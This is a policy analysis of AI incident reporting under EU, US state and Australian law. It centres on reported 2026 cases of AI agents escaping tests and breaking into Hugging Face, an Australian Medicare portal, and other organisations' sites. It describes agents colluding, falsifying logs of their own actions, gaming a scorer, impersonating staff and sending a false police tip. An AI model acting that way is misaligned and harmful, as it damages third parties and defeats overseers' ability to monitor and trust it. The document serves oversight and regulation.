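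Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters says in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the event outside the reporting rules. Bastians and Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Andrš warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that the Act may cover even models they never release.

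The exemption fits OpenAI's unreleased research model much better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol. By OpenAI's account, the research model was behind most of the break-in. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, pointed out in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*. OpenAI could hardly call it a model awaiting release. If the next escape involves only an unreleased model, the case for a duty to report will be weaker.

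The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory. OpenAI had not planned to test its models on Hugging Face, so the exclusion does not clearly apply, even though Hugging Face's servers were real.

The incident would also have to meet the Act's definition of "serious". Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers and some private data, which might not count as harm to property. An OECD monitor that tracks AI incidents in the news did class the event as an incident, because the malfunction led directly to a cyberattack on Hugging Face's infrastructure (OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026)). That label has no legal effect, and the monitor's entries do not represent the OECD's official views.

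No court has ruled on any of this, but reporting was the safer choice for OpenAI because the Code and the Commission's guidelines both treat serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable.

### What the AI Office did

Some accounts say the EU opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. In a speech the same day, Virkkunen said the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and sent "Requests for Information", but she did not name the companies.

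A company can receive a request without being under suspicion. The Commission sent requests to more than 30 AI firms, and some of the requests were about copyright. Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among those required to answer, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

The AI Office's known steps are these:

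- It received OpenAI's notice in July, before it had any power to compel an answer.
- It reviewed documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over voluntarily and judged them insufficient, as Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports from Euronews.
- It then sent formal requests about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.
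- It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since.

On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings might open in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources. Until they do, it is more accurate to say the AI Office is gathering information.

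The requests are still an improvement on July, because they became mandatory when the Commission's powers took effect in August, as Virkkunen had said they would in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. But the replies are the companies' own statements. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups that campaign on AI safety, have urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what companies tell them. They also want the Commission to follow up with its stronger powers, which include testing models, imposing fines and removing models from the market.

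The AI Office may find verification difficult. At the time of Agence Europe's report, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, but they are advisers and cannot spend months reading one company's logs.

### The incidents OpenAI did not report

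OpenAI treated two earlier incidents differently. Both happened in May, and both became public in September.

| | Hugging Face | German website | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the agents did** | Broke into the company's systems | Posted about 18,000 messages on a site they were allowed only to read | Used an online software registry. Researchers say they also tried to exploit a security flaw |
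| **Formal report to the AI Office** | Yes | Apparently not | No |

Independent security researchers revealed the RubyGems incident. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident"). OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. It could not confirm that they had tried to exploit a flaw.

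It is less clear whether OpenAI reported the incident involving the German website. *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the German website incident. Regnier may have been referring to the report on Hugging Face.

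Euractiv suggests that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly and reports only its gravest incidents. That may be right, but the Act gives some support to a narrow reading. If OpenAI's version of the RubyGems incident is correct, there was no harm to report. If the researchers are correct, the agents attempted an attack that caused no known damage. That would probably make it a near miss, which the Act does not require OpenAI to report. The Commission has not said publicly that OpenAI broke the law.

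### California and federal law

Californian officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI. Nobody had been hurt, which rules out most of the events on California's list of reportable events.

The officials' answer is less obvious for deception, which can be reportable before it causes harm. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had studied how to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so California's exclusion for tests meant to provoke deception would not clearly apply.

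Even so, the officials had a reasonable case. The agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, and the law covers deception only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. But the public could not have judged this in time, because California's 15-day deadline, counted from 20 July, would have expired on 4 August, three weeks before the finding about falsified records appeared.

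A similar breach in 2027, when New York's and Illinois's laws will be in force, would probably escape them too.

At the federal level, companies now decide how, when and what to report after such an escape, according to Fischer and Presta. Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's announcement and seven weeks after the discussion draft it was based on, which is fast for Congress, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. If the bill had been law, OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident.

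Hugging Face went to law enforcement, the ordinary route for a victim of hacking. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he did not believe OpenAI had acted maliciously, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. A police inquiry can establish who broke in, but it is a poor way to find out why a model behaved as it did or whether other developers' models might do the same.

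### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

By 29 July, Hugging Face had published an in-depth report on the attack, and OpenAI had published seven bullet points (Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026)). Yet only OpenAI had the full records of its agents' activity. It invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, to examine them.

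| | Terms of the investigation |
|---|---|
| **Time on site** | Six days over three visits |
| **Period covered** | 26 June to 13 July, as set by OpenAI. Almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later |
| **Main evidence** | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| **Out of scope** | Earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's internal investigation and its planned fixes |
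| **Publication** | OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work |
| **Payment** | None, apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 |

This was much better access than METR had for its October review of Anthropic's risk report, and it produced new evidence. About 1,200 agents meant to work separately had communicated with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Early reports said the agents broke in to steal answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored. OpenAI's report describes both motives but gives more weight to the search for answers. A company choosing its fixes needs to know which motive was stronger, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents trying to learn the scoring method.

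A small part of the relevant activity was missing from the data, and there was so much text that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. After the investigators noted in their second report that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set.

The limits on the investigation's scope did more damage. OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it handled early warnings contributed to the incident. One of its teams saw signs of trouble in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the 5 July incident did not grasp how important those signs were. The investigators could not examine why, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI consulted outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, for its own report, but the investigators did not see that report before publication and had no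 remit to confirm it.

The investigators knew that their report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say this influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have much less reason to worry about being invited back.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI wants lawmakers to make seven changes to EU and US state reporting rules. Some would have made far more difference to this incident than others.

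1. Require companies to report near misses. This would have changed nothing about the Hugging Face report, since that was an actual breach. It might have brought the May incidents to the AI Office's attention before July, but only if OpenAI had recognised what it was seeing.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use. This fits the case closely, because the breach began in a test and mostly involved a model that the public could not use. It would end the argument over the EU exemption. In California it would achieve little unless the legislature also counted incidents that injure nobody.
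3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU does not require one, so OpenAI could choose the investigators and the dates they covered. A mandatory investigation could have looked into the missed warnings. METR supports something similar: it wants companies to log incidents systematically and examine the worst in depth, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports.
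4. Make it easier to tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI days earlier. However, an identifying label may not survive if an agent has a reason to remove it, so developers would also need records that they can search quickly when a victim calls.
5. Specify which data developers must keep. OpenAI's staff cleared the agents' messages in early July while repairing a damaged service. They had good reason to hurry, but a rule could have required them to save a copy first.
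6. Try out "safe harbours", which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach without one. A safe harbour might have encouraged it to report the RubyGems incident too, though not if it sincerely believed that nothing had gone wrong.
7. Make developers plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry. OpenAI has promised better isolation, wider monitoring and clearer rules on who can stop a test. The Commission has asked what it changed, but nobody has to publish the answer. Other developers could use the lessons: Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a test, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

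Covering tests and internal use should come first, because the other six changes help little if a company can argue that the law does not apply where the incident began. Independent investigation would add the most new information. Neither change would require making anything dangerous public.

### Objections to wider reporting

A duty to report near misses could overwhelm officials with trivial cases. METR has documented dozens of incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against their developers' intentions, and those are only the ones it knows about. If 30 companies each filed two reports a week, the AI Office would receive 3,120 a year, or 78 for each of 40 safety staff, on top of their other work.

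That is a reason to sort reports by seriousness. A company could send a short monthly list of agents that left a test environment without reaching anyone else's systems, and a full report within days if an agent did reach one. Regulators would need to draw the line between the two carefully. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, point out that earlier proposals made different and even conflicting design choices, and that nobody had worked out when each choice is appropriate. A regulator that wants to spot trends needs many short reports, while one that wants to punish negligence needs fewer, more detailed ones.

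OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face breach and may now face a formal investigation over it. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but officials can act on the facts in it, so another developer could conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, while penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting. This protection should be narrow. It could reasonably stop a prosecutor from using a prompt and honest report as evidence against the company that wrote it, but it should not stop Hugging Face from claiming compensation for the break-in. Staying silent is also risky, as OpenAI found when outside researchers revealed the RubyGems incident.

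Incident records can contain trade secrets and details that would help attackers. OpenAI limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company had contained more than 100. Four days after OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face CEO Delangue called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports.

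This objection is strongest against publication and much weaker against confidential reports to a regulator, which the EU and the three states already protect from disclosure. Sharing lessons with competitors falls in between, because a rival may learn how OpenAI trains its models as well as how to contain its own. Still, the investigators published a long account of the agents' behaviour, and they say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

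## The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agency apparently didn't notice, and learned of the breach from an email that OpenAI sent 83 days later. By contrast, Hugging Face noticed that an AI agent had broken into its systems and told the public within five days.

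### What the agents reached

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The agent was supposed to use published statistics to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria. When it had trouble finding the statistics, it got into parts of the portal that are not open to the public.

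OpenAI's models also went further than they should have at three other public bodies. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the company's account of each incident, and *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the dates on which OpenAI told the three bodies.

| Body | What the models obtained | OpenAI told it on |
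|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Internal files, login credentials and aggregate statistics. The model also ran commands and wrote files on the server | 10 September |
| Victorian Department of Health | Settings of a reporting system and aggregate survey results | 10 September |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | System settings, logs and website metadata | 18 September |
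| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Aggregate statistics that appear to have been public. Attempts to get past access controls failed | 24 September |

OpenAI says its models did not access any individual's medical or crime records. The company later gave notice of a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

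Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Both descriptions are fair. No health records leaked, but an agent looking for a spending figure ran commands on a government server, and the government did not know for almost three months.

### How the news travelled

The timing is unusually well documented because a senator asked for the papers. In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, from which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence, in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

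- **19 June, 4–5 am.** The agent breaks into the portal.
- **12 August.** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally. The team found it while reviewing old training and test runs, a search that OpenAI began after the Hugging Face incident.
- **10 September, 2.42 am.** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
- **11 September, 2.12 pm.** Staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
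- **15 September.** The agency confirms that the weakness is real.
- **19 September.** Nine days after the email, the news has reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

Albanese announced the breach in New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly. Coker (2026) reported the announcement on 24 September in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

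Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI has since admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. The delayed report still contained a mistake, although companies often justify waiting by saying that early reports contain mistakes. After four weeks of investigation, OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but in its public statement of 28 September it said that the model had retrieved some. OpenAI may have corrected this privately in between, but an agency needs to know quickly about exposed credentials so that it can replace them.

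The wording of the email probably slowed the response as well. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia staff first checked whether the weakness existed. The agency's head of information security told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". This would be a sensible way to handle a tip from a stranger, but it was a poor way to handle a message from a company whose own model had already been inside the server. An email with a subject line saying that OpenAI's model had broken into the system on 19 June would have been harder to leave for the daily check.

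### The apology

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee on 6 October.

OpenAI said it had tightened network restrictions on its research models, expanded its monitoring and added controls to block live internet access. It also promised a taskforce of local experts from outside the company, who are to propose better rules for reporting such incidents and ways to secure government systems before the end of 2026. Australian governments and businesses will receive credits from a $1 billion OpenAI fund for cyber defence.

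The taskforce has a deadline, so that promise is easy to check. But OpenAI set up the group that is meant to propose how companies like OpenAI should report. Its proposals could still be good, and the government should compare them with what the affected agencies say they needed.

### Why no law required a warning

Australia had no law requiring an AI developer to tell the government about such an event. Reporting laws for ordinary data breaches usually put the duty on the organisation that holds the data, and in this case that organisation did not know about the breach.

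Foreign laws did not fill the gap. The United States, where OpenAI is based, had no federal law that clearly required reporting, and reports under California's and the EU's laws go to Californian and European officials.

Australia and the United States had both adopted the OECD's AI Principles in 2019 and signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Both texts support safe, accountable development and openness from developers about risks. Neither specifies that a company should warn a foreign government when its model has entered that government's computers, or how soon. OpenAI could therefore wait 29 days without clearly breaking any promise the two governments had made to each other.

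Both countries also belong to the Network, and Australia had helped test agents for cyberattack skills in 2025. That cooperation covered test methods but provided no channel for alerts. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach through its own government, nine days after the news arrived in an inbox for the public.

The American government was in a stronger position when an American company's models caused trouble for it. Within days of Anthropic disclosing a set of incidents in October, the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It is unclear whether this is legally binding, but American companies have strong reasons to listen to the White House. Australia has much less influence over a company in San Francisco.

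### Australia's response

The government's first step, in late September, was to order departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported. The government also commissioned a review from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C).

PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate". It also criticises the government's procedures, finding that they work for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident like this one. Officials were unsure how novel the event was, so they did not consider its wider policy implications early.

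On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans that go beyond some of them. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a new AI safety regulator, which could impose significant penalties on companies that breach safety and security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cyber incidents. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks.

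None of this is in force. The recommendation on reporting is only that the government "consider" a mandatory duty with a time limit, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that accepting it created no rule and set no start date. The government hopes to introduce legislation in 2027. Until then, "rapidly" is a principle, and no one can determine whether a company has complied with it unless Parliament sets a limit in hours and decides which event starts the count.

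The law would also need to cover models that are not for sale. The model in the Medicare case was never meant to be sold, so a duty limited to AI products on the Australian market would not cover an identical breach. A duty based on effects would, because it would apply to any developer whose model enters an Australian system without permission.

Enforcing such a duty against a foreign company is harder. PM&C recommends encouraging frontier developers to do research, training and safety work in Australia, partly to give the government more leverage over them. An Australian office and local staff would give a regulator somebody to question. But the companies could gain leverage too, because a government courting their investment may hesitate to fine them.

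Criminal law is currently of little help, at least in the United States. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US hacking statute requires proof of intentional access, which is difficult when an AI system acts by itself. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges in Australia because it had not technically broken the law. The review suggests a "failure to prevent" offence, under which a developer could be guilty if its model did harm and the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. That would remove the problem of a machine's intent, but lawyers would then argue about which steps were reasonable.

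### Anthropic's visa applications and police tip

At the October hearing in Australia, Anthropic said a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. Three days later, on 9 October, it disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites, including some belonging to American governments.

Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application form. When the copy failed to load, the model submitted the form on the State Department's live website instead. Anthropic's tests produced 20 incomplete applications in this way, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes,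 2026) dates one application to May and the other 19 to August.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which concerned the murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The police flagged the tip as spam and did not investigate it.

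Neither episode resembles the Medicare break-in technically, since both models used forms that were open to anyone. Real harm was still possible, because a more convincing tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person.

Anthropic says it briefed the White House and notified every agency involved, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic did not name the organisations publicly because some had asked it not to. Philadelphia's police publicly called the delay of about two months "unacceptable".

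### Where the time went

"Delay" can refer to several intervals between four dates: when the event occurred, when the developer detected it, when the developer told those affected, and when the public found out. The numbers in brackets are days since the previous date.

| | Medicare portal | Police tip | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Occurrence** | 19 June | 18 July | One in May, 19 in August |
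| **Detection** | By 12 August (up to 54) | Late September (about 65 to 74) | Date not public |
| **Notice to those affected** | 10 September (at least 29) | Early October (fewer than 20) | By 9 October |
| **Publication** | By 24 September (up to 14) | 9 October (up to 8) | 9 October |
| **Occurrence to publication** | Up to 97 days | 83 days | 131 to 161 days for the first, 39 to 69 for the others |

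The Philadelphia police complained about how long it took to detect and report the tip. Detection took nearly all of that time. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of detection, the period New York and Illinois have chosen for the incidents their laws cover, would have brought the news forward by about two weeks at most, and perhaps not at all.

The same rule would have made more difference in Australia. Taking 12 August as the date of detection, Services Australia would have heard:

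| Change | Days from break-in to notice |
|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 83 |
| Notice within 72 hours of detection | 57 |
| Detection within one day, with the same 29-day wait | 30 |
| Both | 4 |

Better monitoring would thus have saved about twice as much time as a notice rule, but the notice rule would have been much easier to follow. OpenAI showed this in July, when it notified Hugging Face one day after tracing the attack to its agents. It had more reason to hurry then, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was looking for the culprit. A legal deadline would protect victims who do not know about a break-in.

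A notice rule has no effect until the developer detects something. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search old records, and it might otherwise never have found it. Faster detection also prevents repeats, which faster notice often can't do. If Anthropic had caught the visa application in May and corrected the test, it could have avoided the 19 in August.

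Some of the delay in Australia occurred within government, including the 36 hours the alert sat in the inbox and the further week before the country's cyber security coordinator heard about it. A staffed contact point for such alerts would shorten that part of the delay, but a duty on developers would not.

A delay before publication, by contrast, can be useful. Services Australia needed time to secure the portal, and officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A law could sensibly set a short deadline for telling the victim and a longer one for telling the public, with an extension if the weakness has not been fixed.

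Legislators cannot order a company to detect an event by a certain date, but they can require conditions that make detection likely. Anthropic has adopted one possible condition by switching off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch this kind of behaviour. A permanent ban would make it harder to develop models that can do research on the web, because saved copies of websites are an imperfect substitute. Australia could instead write Anthropic's temporary policy into its planned safety rules, allowing a developer to connect a model under test to the live internet only after showing that it would notice within hours if the model did something it should not.

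## Incidents that involve several firms or open-weight models

OpenAI built and ran the model that broke into the Medicare portal, and kept the records, so it was clear that OpenAI should have told Australia. It is less clear who should report an incident when a developer hires another company to test its model, or when somebody downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home. The incident-reporting laws in the EU and the three US states require the model's developer or provider to report, but in these cases it may know less about the incident than anyone else involved.

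### Google's Gemini in an outside laboratory's test

In May 2026, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a test of its hacking skills. Irregular, a security company that tests models for several leading developers, ran the test. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September.

Gemini was supposed to retrieve information from a fictional company inside a simulated network. Irregular's staff had missed that the invented name matched a real company's, and the model had internet access. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini stopped when it identified its targets as real companies. Google said that the intrusions did no damage and that it did not regard them as misalignment (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026).

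Irregular accepts that it made a mistake with the name. Responsibility for the internet access is less clear. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the access was unintentional, but also that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Each side could have believed the other had dealt with the danger.

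| | Google | Irregular | The three companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Could see the event** | Possibly, if it kept and read records of the model's output | Yes, in the test logs | Only as unexplained activity on their own systems |
| **Could stop it** | Yes, by cutting off access to the model | Yes, by ending the run or disconnecting it | Only if they noticed it |
| **Knew whom it affected** | From late July, when word reached the developers | By late July | They could not easily have known who was behind it |
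| **Had a duty to report** | Probably not, since this was a test before release and nobody was hurt | No, because the four laws cover developers and providers | Perhaps, under data-breach law, if the model reached personal data |

Irregular was best placed to detect the event and still took about two months or more to find it. The problem occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Most monitoring software was little help, because a hacking test fills the logs with entries that look like attacks. Clients also typically want results within 48 to 72 hours.

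Occasional spot checks would not be enough. If the true rate of real intrusions were 1 in 10,000, a laboratory that ran 5,000 such simulations would have about a 39% chance of at least one. If exactly one occurred, a reviewer who read a random 2% of the transcripts would have only a 2% chance of seeing it.

Irregular's proposed remedies include rechecking the invented names before each run, since people keep registering new internet addresses. This check is close to an operational standard, because an inspector could ask for a record of it. Irregular also wants to write down each test's set-up and assumptions with the customer, and to agree in advance on how to share transcripts after an incident. Developers could put all of this in their contracts without waiting for a law.

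### Why the public heard so late

Fischer and Presta point out that Google told the public about the intrusions nearly two months after learning of them, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The disclosure came between 110 and 140 days after the intrusions happened.

Google says it made sure the three companies knew, and Irregular says much the same. Neither statement gives the date the companies found out, which is the date that matters most to them.

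Irregular could have told the public sooner, but it left that decision to its customers. It said it had timed its account to follow comments from all the relevant customers, yet the account appeared before Google's confirmation and named no developer, so readers could not learn from it that Gemini was involved. Irregular's discretion is understandable, because a testing company that names its clients without permission may lose them. Such a company would find it easier to accept a duty to report confidentially to a regulator, and the regulator would not have to rely on the customer to come forward.

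The UK AI Security Institute was much quicker to disclose an incident in its own tests. Between 25 and 28 July, agents went beyond the limits of the testing in 10 of 122 runs, and the news was public by early August. UK AISI counted 19 cases, 17 involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute needs developers' goodwill too, so it may have been quicker because it is a public body with no paying clients, though one example is not enough to prove that.

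Sharing a laboratory can expose several developers to the same fault, but it can also help them learn of it. Similar incidents in Irregular's tests involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Irregular says that the disclosures its customers made from 30 July onwards all stem from the same fault, so counting each company's announcement as a separate failure would overstate the number of causes. Once one customer had worked with Irregular on the problem, the other developers could learn of it too. Google might still not know about the problem if it had used its own laboratory.

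### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

In October 2026, agents tested by a small evaluation company, Trajectory Labs, interfered with the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated its staff. The agents accessed no private data.

Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, summarises both organisations' accounts. Trajectory Labs had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents went to Epoch's site to look for answers that did not exist. Trajectory Labs redirected them to a copy of the site, but the agents recognised the copy and twice went back to the real site.

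| | Developers of the models | Trajectory Labs | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Could see the event** | Possibly, if the models ran on their servers | Yes, in its records of the test | Yes, as traffic to its site |
| **Could stop it** | Possibly, by cutting off access | Yes, by ending the test | Partly, by blocking the traffic |
| **Knew whom it affected** | Only if they read the records closely | Yes | Yes, once it noticed |
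| **Had a duty to report** | Probably not, since nobody was harmed | No | No, since the agents reached no private data |

Both organisations published anyway, on the same day in November. Trajectory Labs disclosed that its oversight had lapsed when a manager went on medical leave. Other testers can use this kind of detail, but a company's lawyers would often prefer to leave it out.

Epoch AI used its account to propose three minimum standards for companies that test models:

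- **Informed consent before a test.** The owner of a website would agree to the test first. To make this checkable, the tester could get written permission that names the site, the dates and somebody to call in an emergency. It would not have helped in the Gemini case, because Irregular did not know that a real company was involved.
- **Active monitoring during the test.** "Active" needs a definition, such as a named person on duty who can end the run. The medical leave shows that there should also be a named deputy.
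- **Full reporting afterwards.** This would have made the biggest difference to the public in the Gemini case, but only with a deadline and a rule on whether the tester or the developer has to publish.

Neely thinks such voluntary reports already serve some of the functions of a regulator. He compares them with Lloyd's Register, which insurers paid to find out which ships were likely to sink, decades before governments regulated shipping. He also thinks each of the two reporting organisations had good reason to be candid, because it could be certain that the other would publish.

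That is a plausible explanation of this case, but it depends on a victim that notices the intrusion, can read its own server records and has an audience. Epoch AI met all three conditions. Services Australia did not notice its intruder, and a small firm with poor security may not either. Neely concedes that two reports are limited evidence and that self-reporting has failed before.

### What each party can log

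In both cases, the evidence was spread over several organisations. Ordinary services built on AI models involve even more. The table shows what each party can usually record when the model runs on the developer's servers or a cloud company's. Contracts and privacy settings may limit what they can record.

| Party | What it can log | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Prompts, the model's answers, its requests to use tools, and the business account that paid | Who is using the business's application, and what happened after a tool acted |
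| Cloud host | Who rented the machine, when it ran and which addresses it contacted | The content, if the customer encrypts it or the contract protects it |
| Application maker | The user's account, the agent's permissions, and each action and its result | Whether the same model is failing in other companies' products |
| User | The request and the outcome | Most of the steps in between |
| Affected outsider | The time of each request to its system and the address it came from | Who sent the agent, and why |

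A developer that hosts its own model can also intervene. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions when the agent does something consequential, such as transferring sensitive data. The service can stop a conversation if the agent seems to have misread the user's instructions. In the earlier example of the Brazilian shopkeepers, such a service might have detected the customer files going to a stranger.

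The review runs separately from the agent's work, so the agent may finish a harmful action before the service stops it. OpenAI also warns that the monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. So an application maker still needs its own controls, such as asking a person to approve any message that contains customer records.

A useful incident report has to combine several of these records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing reporting processes are insufficient for understanding incidents with agents, and that investigators need structured information such as the user's prompts. A prompt can show whether the user asked for the harmful action or the agent chose it. The affected outsider does not have that prompt, and often the cloud host does not either.

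Keeping every prompt puts privacy and confidentiality at risk, because people include medical details and business secrets in them. A law could require companies to keep prompts for a fixed period and hand them over only to an investigator looking into a particular incident. It should also require companies to store the records where agents cannot alter them. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident found that agents had falsified some records of their own actions.

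The duties could be divided according to what each firm knows. Whichever firm first learns of an intrusion should warn the victim at once. The firm running the agent should file the report, since it knows the task and the permissions. The developer and the cloud host should have to preserve their records and supply them on request. Under this division, Irregular would have reported the Gemini intrusions to a regulator, and Google would have handed over any records it held.

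### When no developer can see the use

When someone other than the developer runs an open-weight model, the first row of the table is empty. If the model runs on a rented machine, the cloud host has some records. If it runs on the user's own computer, the user may hold the only log and can delete it. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. The companies in Paris acknowledged this danger but did not promise any particular measure against it.

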